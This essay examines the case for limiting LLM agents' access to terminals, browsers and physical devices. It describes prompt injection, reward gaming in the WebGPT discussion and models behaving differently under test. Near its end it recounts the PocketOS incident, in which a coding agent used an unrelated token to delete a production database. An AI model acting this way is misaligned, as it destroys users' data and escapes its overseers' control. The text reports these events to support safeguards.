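# Giving language-model agents access to computers, browsers and physical devices: the case for limiting it before the models grow stronger

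## What changes when a language model can act as well as write?

A large language model is a program that, on its own, can only take in text and produce more text. Over the past few years, developers have connected these models to ordinary software that runs commands, clicks on web pages or sends signals to machines in response to the model's output. The result is an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results until it stops or someone stops it. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. It also carries out the model's *tool calls*, which are structured requests for actions such as running a command or clicking a button.

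People now use agents to write and test software, book travel, manage calendars and move money, and developers have published tools that let agents steer drones. People in AI safety still disagree about how much of this access to give agents, and how soon. Much of the disagreement depends on fairly mundane details of how an agent works.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" into Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic. The file holds login code, and the tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Anthropic uses this example in its guide for developers, and the session goes roughly like this:

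1. The harness sends the model the programmer's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call: run the command `npm test`. Nothing has happened on the computer yet. The call is only text in a fixed format.
3. The harness checks whether the call may go ahead and, if so, runs the command.
4. The harness adds the command's output (three failures) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
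5. The model outputs calls to read the code file and the test file, and the harness returns their contents.
6. The model outputs an edit to the code, then another call to run the tests. All three pass.
7. The model outputs a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) notes that a single user request could set off hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

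At step 3, the harness, not the model, checks whether the call is permitted. Claude Code looks first for a written rule that forbids the call, then for one that requires asking, then for one that allows it. If no rule decides the case, the session's mode determines what happens. In manual mode, the harness shows an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky; according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions start in this mode. Another mode bypasses the approval checks, and Anthropic advises developers to use it only in containers and other isolated environments.

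When the rules block a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to consider other routes to the same outcome as well as the obvious one.

If the call goes out to another system, such as a bank or a code-hosting site, that system makes its own check, but the check is weaker than it looks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who asked for the task, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. The service can establish who is calling (*authentication*), but a valid password does not show whether the user ever delegated this particular action (*authorization*).

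### When the error is the act

When a chatbot suggests a course of action, a person has to carry it out. The model lists the steps and, as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. Granados means this as a complaint, and a fair one, since the model cannot see what is really happening and the person loses hours to coordination. But this clumsy arrangement has a safety benefit, because a wrong step does nothing until somebody carries it out, and that person may notice the mistake first.

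Write access removes the pause. If the model outputs a wrong command and the harness runs it, the model's error is itself the act.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to find room in a user's calendar for a meeting and does so by deleting existing events. In a chat window this would only be a silly suggestion, but an agent with write access to the calendar deletes the events. The same model could do either, without bad intent or special skill.

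An agent with tools only for reasoning can deceive its user but cannot act by itself, as Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of agents' tools. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because people do follow bad advice and paste commands they don't understand into terminals, and an approval prompt nominally puts a person back between an agent's output and the act. Stein argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. A developer can therefore change the risk without changing the model, and the case for limiting access before models become more capable starts from that fact.

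### The vocabulary of access

*Read access* lets an agent see something without changing it. *Write access* lets it change or delete something outside the conversation. Sharma and Grossman separate a third kind, *create*, from write access, so that a calendar agent could add a meeting without being able to remove old ones. Read access also carries risks, because it can expose private data and it lets strangers' text into the agent's input.

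A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves to a system what its holder may do. Agents often work with their user's credentials. Claude Code, started in a terminal, can run any command its user could run, subject to permission checks. An agent's *reach* is everything it can change, either directly or by using what it can obtain from its starting position. Its reach is therefore hard to determine from a list of its tools. If it can open a file that contains a database password, the database is also within its reach, even if nobody intended that.

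*Least privilege* is the security principle of granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Access for current agents often goes well beyond this. Sharma and Grossman describe the usual arrangement as all-or-nothing: to let an agent add one event, the user must give it access to the whole calendar interface. Their system, AC4A, lets a user grant much narrower permissions, such as reading the events of a single day. They acknowledge that an agent restricted to permitted actions can still choose the wrong one.

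A *sandbox* is an isolated environment meant to limit what the code run inside it can affect, for instance by blocking access to the network and to files outside one folder. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Codex's sandbox applies only to the built-in tool for running commands, Bolin explains, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

In a *prompt injection*, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A web page might contain a line telling any visiting agent to forward its user's emails. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to the models themselves, which have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers try to add one by training models to give priority to real instructions or by marking which text is data, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*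 describes these methods as overlays on an underlying technology that lacks the distinction. It recommends thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from industries where failure can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies it to the most advanced AI systems. AISI breaks it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. The setting matters a great deal for agents. A sound case for a model that answers questions does not show that the same model is safe with a command line, because the added access changes the system.

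### Terminals, browsers and actuators

Most of the access in dispute comes through a terminal, where a user types commands to a computer; through a web browser signed in to someone's accounts; or through an *actuator*, a component that turns a signal into physical movement, heat, flow or force.

| | Terminal | Signed-in browser | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can change | Files, programs and settings, plus remote systems that the available credentials open | Whatever the account holder could change by clicking: messages, bookings, payments, sharing settings | Physical things: the position of a robot arm, the temperature of an oven, the flow through a valve |
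| How fast | Often under a second, and one command can alter thousands of files | Usually seconds per page, though a submitted form can take effect at once | At the pace of the machine, from milliseconds for a motor to hours for an oven |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often for edited files; for a deleted database, only with a backup | Sometimes, if the site allows cancellation or a refund; rarely for a message someone has read | The arm can move back, but the broken object or the injury remains |
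| Who else is affected | Colleagues who share the code, and customers of the systems it runs | Recipients, sellers, and anyone who shares the account | Anyone nearby, including people who never agreed to use the device |

Coding agents have an undo function, but it is easy to expect too much of it. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can go back. Anthropic warns that these snapshots cover only file changes. They cannot reverse an action on a database, on another company's service or on software already released to customers. Anthropic also notes that even on the user's own machine, if a command changes a file that the agent's editing tools have not touched, rewinding will not restore it.

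The columns also overlap. A terminal command can open a browser, and either can send instructions to a machine connected to the network. All three are presented to the model in much the same way, as a named tool with a description and some blanks to fill in. The format of a tool call doesn't show whether it will move a file or a robotic arm.

### How far access has spread

Developers now often connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. AISI compares it to a universal plug. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, for a calendar, a cryptocurrency wallet or a web browser, and any compatible agent can use the tools that the server offers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times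 a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

The Model Context Protocol specification tells developers to treat tools as "arbitrary code execution" and requires applications to get the user's consent before invoking any of them. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce these rules. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only hints, and a server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol treats unlabelled tools as destructive by default.

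A larger difficulty is that the danger often comes from combining capabilities. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out. The safety of a tool that searches email therefore depends on what else is connected. Simple restrictions exist, but few people switch them on. About 17% of users enable the read-only mode offered by GitHub, the code-hosting company, though some of the rest presumably need write access.

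The best evidence on what people connect to their agents is Stein's study, which covers November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a public registry, for MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates, of which 19,388 were genuine. These offered 177,436 tools, which a language model sorted into three classes. Perception tools fetch and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time.

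Action tools made up 36% of the tools on offer, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Among tools published by registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

The study shows that people are increasingly installing servers that can write, which is arguably more useful to know about agents' reach than how often they write. It does not show that 65% of what agents do is write, because a download records an installation, not a tool call, and the method credits each installation to every tool on the server, used or not. Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. The data also leave out servers that run remotely and may overrepresent what developers are trying out. The starting figure of 27% is based on far fewer downloads than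 the later one, with about 80,000 in January 2025 against 14 million in February 2026.

Later counts are larger but measure different things. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) found 696,291 tools on 123,069 public servers in May 2026, which shows what developers have built but not who uses it. Figures for actual tool calls are scattered and come from individual companies. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, counts more than five million tool calls through its MCP server every working day.

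Most of this activity is still programming, with software and IT servers accounting for 90% of the downloads in Stein's data. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. The exception is finance, where the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of these are for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse. Public servers for drone navigation and medication management also exist, but Stein found relatively few tools for high-stakes work outside finance.

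The shift towards general-purpose tools makes agents' actions harder to govern. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, and a company can block it by name. A browser tool can fetch either a file the user needs or malware, so its name doesn't show whether a particular use is harmful.

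## Why limit access before models become more capable?

People who want early limits generally accept that agents will have some access to computers, accounts and machines. They propose starting with little access and widening it as evidence comes in. They want to build the limits now, while models are still weak enough for them to hold. The idea predates language-model agents and grew out of a disagreement about whether an advanced AI needs to take actions at all.

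### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared a highly capable AI would pursue its own goals at humanity's expense. According to *Tool AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky agreed that an AI acting by itself could be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build one. His example of an alternative, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings.

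Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and the next-best actions, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all software, so they can choose which kind of program to run.

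The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that the choice would not last. The economic half of the reply is about speed. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a process, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. The person's share of the time also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes an hour, including six minutes for human approval. If the AI's part becomes ten times faster, the job takes just over eleven minutes, and approval takes up more than half of that. A competitor who drops the approval step can then finish in less than half the time.

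The other half of the reply is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can limit itself to answering questions, so in principle it can match any tool, and it can do better where actions help. For instance, a system that picks its own experiments learns more from the same effort than one that has to take whatever data it receives.

Gwern's forecast of a shift towards agents has held up very well. Stein's counts of downloaded agent tools show users moving towards tools that act. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that AI companies make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern also doubted that tool mode would be safe. A person checking the output can miss a bad answer, and the tool's summary may leave out the one drawback that matters.

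Gwern's essay is weaker as an argument against limits. Many of the useful "actions" it lists, such as choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on or which examples to learn from, happen inside the computer that runs the model and don't require access to a company's live database. There are also many options between a program that only gives advice and one that may do anything. High-frequency trading programs act far too quickly for anyone to approve each trade, yet firms can cap what they buy and sell. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software sent out a flood of unintended orders in 2012, losing the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. An automatic cap could have stopped most of those orders.

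Karnofsky's two steps can still be separated in today's agents, since the harness can either run a command or show it to a person. His confidence that a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone is harder to justify now. Gwern thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, proved good at imitating agents even though it was trained only to predict text.

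### The argument over WebGPT

The question became practical in December 2021, when *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the live web. OpenAI tightly limited its access, so the model could send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links but could not fill in forms.

Leaving out forms mattered because of how the model was trained. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and this model scored well when people found its answers convincing and well referenced. The researchers noted that, with access to forms, the model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The people who demonstrated the task never had to do this, but if the model stumbled on the trick, training would probably reinforce it.

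Nakano and colleagues considered the actual risk very low, since the model had so few actions available and was nowhere near capable of obtaining more. (The restriction was slightly imperfect, because following a link by convention only fetches a page, but on many websites it can log a user out or delete a file.) They nevertheless concluded that the more capable a model is, the stronger the proof of safety should be before it gets web access, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which are traps meant to expose exploitative behaviour early.

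Jacob Hilton, who led the project with three colleagues, defended it a few weeks later in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He wrote that the fear that such work would let AI "out of the box" deserved to be taken seriously, but that the case for it was weak. He argued that models need less access to cause harm as they improve, so restrictions must be severe to add much safety, and severe restrictions hinder research. He also expected early experiments to reveal risks while the stakes were low and give institutions practice in handling them.

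Later that year Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued the point with Hilton on the site. Habryka objected to the direction of the work, which meant training a model in a setting that rewards initiative and where many of its actions have permanent effects, and encouraging others to do the same. He didn't think that connecting GPT-3 to the web was dangerous in itself. He agreed that it was worth finding risky behaviour early, provided that researchers used strong safeguards and made clear that such work would soon have to stop. But he could not follow Hilton's reasoning about the drawbacks of restricting access. To Habryka, if even a little access would be enough for a capable model to do great harm, that seemed a reason to accept severe restrictions. He also thought that moderate ones would help.

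Another researcher in the discussion defended WebGPT on different grounds, arguing that most of the danger comes from making models smarter. On this view, it is better to have a weaker model that can do more than a smarter one that is confined. If a laboratory relies on confinement for safety, the first failure would be catastrophic, and the laboratory may have convinced itself that a dangerous model is safe.

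The case for limiting access now depends largely on whether a partial restriction gives partial safety. Hilton assumed that it mostly doesn't, which is plausible for a model that looks for ways around its limits and has the skill to find them. But the assumption seems wrong for a model that simply makes mistakes, because an agent that deletes the wrong records by accident will delete fewer of them if it can reach fewer. Hilton also described training models on tasks that require real-world side effects as a bright line that researchers should think carefully about crossing. Agents that send emails and make payments are well past the equivalent line for everyday use.

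### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI returned to the subject two years later in a white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). It gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have prevented this by training a more reliable model, the company running the assistant by disabling purchases without approval, the user by not delegating purchasing, and the airline by requiring a person's consent.

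"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a white paper by Shavit and colleagues, proposes restrictions of this sort as baseline practice. Users would approve large irreversible transactions, agents might have no access to weapons at all, and a long-running agent would time out until a person reauthorised it. The paper also warns that such rules may not last. An agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it, and existing sandboxes may not hold highly capable agents. The paper insists that operators weigh each restriction against the usefulness it removes.

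In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses among tools a developer has provided, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, while semi-autonomous systems can supply many of the benefits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking one warning system against another.

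*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take in sequence. A few actions taken together are not much riskier than the same actions taken separately, but nobody can be sure that this holds for thousands or millions of optimised actions. Regulators could apply this limit because developers know what actions a system can take and can count them, whereas defining a dangerous state of the world is close to impossible.

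However, both of these proposals mostly restrict an agent's autonomy, which is separate from its reach. An agent that can write any code for a week inside a sealed computer has a great deal of autonomy but almost no reach. A payment bot with a single tool has little autonomy, yet its first wrong transfer can empty an account. The case for limiting access applies more directly to the payment bot.

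In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. One part of it would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. This resembles Karnofsky's tool, but Bengio and his colleagues want to remove the system's goals as well as its access. They also partly answer Gwern's point about competition, since a company could keep its agents and still get some of the safety by using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail would have to be accurate about the unusual actions for which data are scarce.

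### The premises

The case for acting early combines five claims, and they are not equally strong.

The strongest reason to limit access early is that a model can only cause harm through the systems it can reach. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent that only has to summarise an email. If it can also see tools for sending and deleting mail, its safety depends on the model refusing whatever instructions a hostile message contains. Without those tools, the agent can't send or delete mail even if the model follows the instructions. They treat every visible tool as a temporary grant of authority, which the harness should make only when the task requires it and someone has authorised it.

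An agent can also act through other agents. It may have no access to payroll data but still have the authority to approve another agent's request for it, or it may write to a file that a more powerful agent reads and acts on. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that permissions that each look harmless in a review can be harmful in combination. Parisel therefore includes in an agent's exposure the actions of every other agent it could substantially influence. This is deliberately pessimistic, since an agent that could influence another may never do so.

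Testing lags behind capability, partly because rare failures matter but are hard to observe. Agents often have to take long sequences of correct actions to succeed, as Shavit and colleagues note, so rare errors compound. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error at each action, a task with 300 actions would go wrong about 3% of the time. If a model takes a harmful action once in 5,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, the tester would need to run about 150,000 tasks without a failure, and would have to repeat most of that testing for a new model.

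This claim is strong for rare and unforeseen failures but weaker for narrow jobs, where a company can test nearly everything the agent will meet. The real world also contains situations that no test designer thought of. Shavit and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which were deployed more slowly than expected for much the same reason.

Access is also hard to withdraw once people depend on it. Shavit and colleagues worry about agents becoming like the banking system or the electric grid, which nobody can switch off without doing great damage. Reliance can grow fast. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the rise was steepest when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

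If that guess is right, it also shows how a stronger model can take over access that people granted to a weaker one. A company may be able to upgrade an agent just by changing the model's name in a settings file. The passwords, connected services and approval rules stay the same, and nobody has to decide whether the new model should have them. The evidence for lasting dependence is weaker than the evidence for rapid uptake. Spending shows that people find agents useful, but not that they would be unable to stop using them. An administrator can usually revoke a password in minutes, and the obstacle to doing so is that the agent's work would stop too.

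Supporters of early limits also argue that limits work best on models that cannot get around them. A folder permission stops a model that opens the wrong directory by mistake, but it may not stop one that can find a flaw in the operating system. Hilton was not persuaded by a version of this argument in which there is a period when AI can do serious damage but cannot yet escape from a sandbox. Habryka replied that much AI safety research seemed to assume such a period.

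Limits on access may be weakest when people need them most. Supporters can answer that a weakened limit is still useful and that organisations need years of practice to build good ones. That answer fails if stronger models can defeat every limit completely, and incidents in AI laboratories' own tests during 2026 have made this worry more concrete. The claim about timing is a reason to act early, but it doesn't establish how long the protection will last.

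The last claim is that the loss from waiting is limited. A company that keeps an agent out of its live systems loses, at most, the value of the work the agent would have done there. An agent with access can destroy much more than that. During a half-hour repair, it might delete records that took ten years to collect. The company can also reverse its decision to wait a month later, but it may never recover deleted records. This argument seems right for most office and programming work, but it is less convincing where delay is itself dangerous. Defenders against a fast computer attack may lose the network while they wait for permission to disconnect a machine, and patients can die waiting for a treatment that an agent would have helped to find.

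### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see how these claims fit together:

**expected yearly loss = tasks per year × chance of a harmful action per task × loss within reach**

Model developers mostly work on the middle term. Access limits change the last one. All the figures in the following example are invented.

If a company gives an agent 10,000 programming tasks a year and the agent takes a harmful action in 1 task out of 5,000, it takes two harmful actions a year. If the agent can reach only a test system, a copy that no customer uses, each harmful action costs $500 to repair, or $1,000 a year. If it can also reach production, the live system that customers depend on, each costs $1 million, or $2 million a year.

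The company then moves to a successor that takes a harmful action in 1 task out of 50,000, a tenth of the previous model's rate. Because the new model is better, staff give it 200,000 tasks a year. It takes four harmful actions a year, twice as many as the model it replaced.

The successor is also better at getting around obstacles. If 1 in 100 of its harmful actions gets from the test system into production, the company should expect this to happen once every 25 years, at an average cost of $40,000 a year. Repairs to the test system add about $2,000.

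| | Harmful actions a year | Yearly loss if confined to the test system | Yearly loss with production access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Successor | 4 | about $42,000 | $4 million |

The limit has weakened, since the company's loss with it in place has grown forty-two-fold. But it still prevents about 99% of the loss the company would suffer if it gave the successor production access. That share would fall to about 90% if 1 in 10 harmful actions got past the limit, and to about 50% if half did.

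These results depend on some generous assumptions. The example treats harmful actions and breakouts as unrelated, which may be wrong. A model that does harm in pursuit of a goal may well have a reason to break out of the test system, while one that does harm by mistake has no particular reason to. For goal-directed harm, 1 in 100 could be far too optimistic. Averages also hide the difference between losing $40,000 every year and losing $1 million at once, which could put a small firm out of business.

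Many failures can also happen at once. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose chatbot normally fails on 1% of loan applications, with just enough staff to handle those. If a shared flaw makes every copy of the chatbot fail on the same day, lending stops, but the formula would show only a slightly higher average.

### Learning from early use

Critics of early limits argue that people learn how agents fail by letting them work. According to Shavit and colleagues, the best test available in 2023 was to run the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to those in which it would be used. Real use includes strange requests from customers, badly labelled files and systems that nobody remembers setting up. If failures are going to happen, the critics argue, it is better for them to happen first with today's models, whose mistakes are usually survivable, than with models that can do far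 more damage. Limiting access now might also mean that nobody knows how to supervise powerful models when they arrive.

This objection has the most evidence behind it. The usual reply is that engineers can observe an agent's actions without bearing their full consequences. In the invented example, the first model takes the same two harmful actions whether or not it can reach production, and the engineers see both, but the actions cost $1,000 in the test system instead of $2 million in production. A company can also let an agent propose changes to a live system for some months and compare its proposals with what the staff did.

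A test copy of a system never fully matches the original, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Some lessons will therefore come only from real access. This favours granting access in stages, starting with reversible actions, and counts against any limit with no procedure for relaxing it. Habryka's condition that researchers who run a risky experiment to learn from it should decide in advance what would make them stop also seems sensible.

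### A sudden jump in access

Limiting access now may also make agents more dangerous later. *LLMs as a planning overhang* observes that language models which can plan well but do not act are fairly harmless by themselves, but would speed things up greatly once agents arrived. Since machine-learning researchers will build agents anyway, it considers reversing the usual advice by accelerating work on agents and slowing work on models that plan. The first influential agents would then still be poor planners. On this view, a long period of strict limits is the worst option, because models keep growing more capable in the meantime and somebody eventually lifts the limits.

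The danger here comes from removing a barrier all at once. If access widens in steps, each depending on evidence from the last, no large gap has to build up. Some AI developers already tie safeguards to measured capability in roughly this way. The argument also seems to fit the world of a few years ago better than today's, since programmers already use agents every day. Most of the remaining choices are about particular kinds of access, such as whether a coding agent should hold the credentials for a live database.

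The objection is stronger where agents have barely been used. If the operators of a power grid refuse all agents for ten years and then connect a very capable one under pressure to cut costs, they will have neither experience nor tested controls. Trials on a simulator, and later on equipment that cannot hurt anyone, would prepare them better than a ban. But if the objection is that capability runs ahead of experience, slowing the growth of capability would help as much as speeding up access, and perhaps more.

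### Lost benefits

Limiting agents' access means losing some of their benefits, even when nothing goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues compare a tool that only classifies medical scans with an agent that also compiles the report and asks the patient basic follow-up questions. The tool makes a radiologist slightly faster, while the agent could leave time for many more patients. If a hospital forbids the agent, some of those patients wait longer. These losses grow as agents improve, so a rule that does little harm in its first year may do a great deal by its fifth.

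The invented example roughly shows how much inconvenience a limit is worth. For the first model, keeping the agent out of production saves nearly $2 million over 10,000 tasks, or about $200 a task. For the successor, it saves about $4 million over 200,000 tasks, or about $20 a task, which is what ten minutes of checking costs if the engineer is paid $120 an hour. A manual check that was clearly worthwhile for the first model is therefore barely worthwhile for the second, even though the total loss at stake has doubled. The objection succeeds against slow limits that apply to every action, but it is weaker against automatic limits and against rules that require a person's attention only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

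Automatic limits can be unobtrusive. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found by experiment that the environment in which ChatGPT runs code blocks general outgoing internet connections. The code can still install software packages through a controlled internal route, which covers one of the most common reasons for wanting a connection. Iyer and Babu tested their method of hiding risky tools from agents on seven commercially hosted models. It eliminated the unauthorised exposure of high-risk tools, and the agents could still complete tasks that legitimately needed one. However, these were controlled tests with carefully labelled tools, and ordinary offices are messier. The protection also failed when the researchers let an attacker forge the authorisation.

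Limiting access will still mean losing some of the benefits of using agents. An agent that has to wait for a credential sometimes finishes late, and a company that grants access cautiously will turn down some jobs that would have gone well. Supporters of limits should take these losses into account, and for the most valuable uses the losses may be too great to justify the limits.

### Rivals and open-weight models

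Even a company convinced by these arguments may feel unable to act on them alone. Shavit and colleagues describe coding agents that work quickly but occasionally introduce serious security flaws. One firm starts using them without supervision, and its competitors copy it because they fear losing customers. Soon every firm has vulnerable software, although each would have preferred to go more slowly. The pressure is even stronger between armies. Gwern describes the American military moving gradually towards autonomous drones despite its promises to keep people in control.

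Restraint by one developer may also change little. Researchers at Facebook published a language model that used a search engine about six months before WebGPT appeared. Today anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and connect it to whatever they like. The careful developer then loses business and influence without stopping others from building dangerous agents.

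A company that limits its own agents also protects itself. In the invented example, the firm that confines the successor model saves almost $4 million a year whatever its rivals do. A competitor with unrestricted agents may ship features sooner, but its agents may also delete customers' data. Firms already pay for backups and access controls without an international agreement requiring them.

That reasoning covers only the company's own losses. If its agent injures a bystander or leaks another firm's secrets, the company may save money by taking the risk, so self-interest is no longer enough to restrain it. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that a careless firm pays for what it does to others. This liability would make the race less attractive, though it does little to deter an operator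 who is anonymous or bankrupt.

Limits on access can also restrict agents built on open-weight models, because the owner of a bank account or a factory controls access to it regardless of who trained the model. An agent built on a downloaded model still needs a credential from somebody, and a bank can refuse large transfers by agents without knowing which model they use. Limits set by the owners of valuable systems therefore apply whether or not the model's developer was careful.

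Limits on access do not stop an attacker who uses a capable model to break in. A hospital can restrict its own agents, but the attacker will not observe least privilege or wait for evidence of safety. The hospital's restrictions can still reduce the number of powerful credentials available for the attacker to steal.

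## What has gone wrong when agents run commands on computers?

A terminal is usually the broadest tool an agent has, because a single line of text can start almost any program on the machine, including programs that delete files, send requests over the internet, or manage rented servers and databases. Programmers also tend to leave credentials in ordinary files so that their scripts can log in without asking for a password, and the agent can then access whatever those credentials unlock.

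This makes it hard to write rules about commands. A company could forbid its cloud provider's delete command and still lose data through `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. Prompt injection can steer an agent towards such commands, but several of the best-known accidents happened without any attacker.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that the agent came across a credential that didn't match. It then found a different token in a file unrelated to the task and used `curl` to send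 a single request to Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. The request deleted the storage volume that held the live database, which Crane said took nine seconds.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume, though nobody had told it to delete a database.

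The two companies disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. He complained that every Railway token in effect had full powers. Abdelwahab answered that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project and that this one had the widest access available, but he conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Both could be largely right, because the options Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token restricted to PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete the live database.

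The backups are also in dispute. According to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased both, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he still didn't know whether he would get the data back.

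The data came back two days after the loss, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had recovered all of it. He explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. The familiar story that an agent destroyed a database and every backup comes from Crane's account during the outage.

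A delay on deletions would have prevented the crisis. Railway's dashboard already kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but the older programming interface that the agent called deleted it immediately. Railway added the delay to that interface within days. A delay like this protects data even when the token grants too much access and the agent's judgement is poor, as long as somebody notices the deletion in time.

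Written instructions had not stopped the agent. Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both told it to avoid destructive actions that nobody had requested. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and he published this as a confession. The list suggests that the rules were in the model's context, but it is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did. A model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible account from the conversation so far and has no log of its earlier reasoning to check it against.

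### Live databases and test databases

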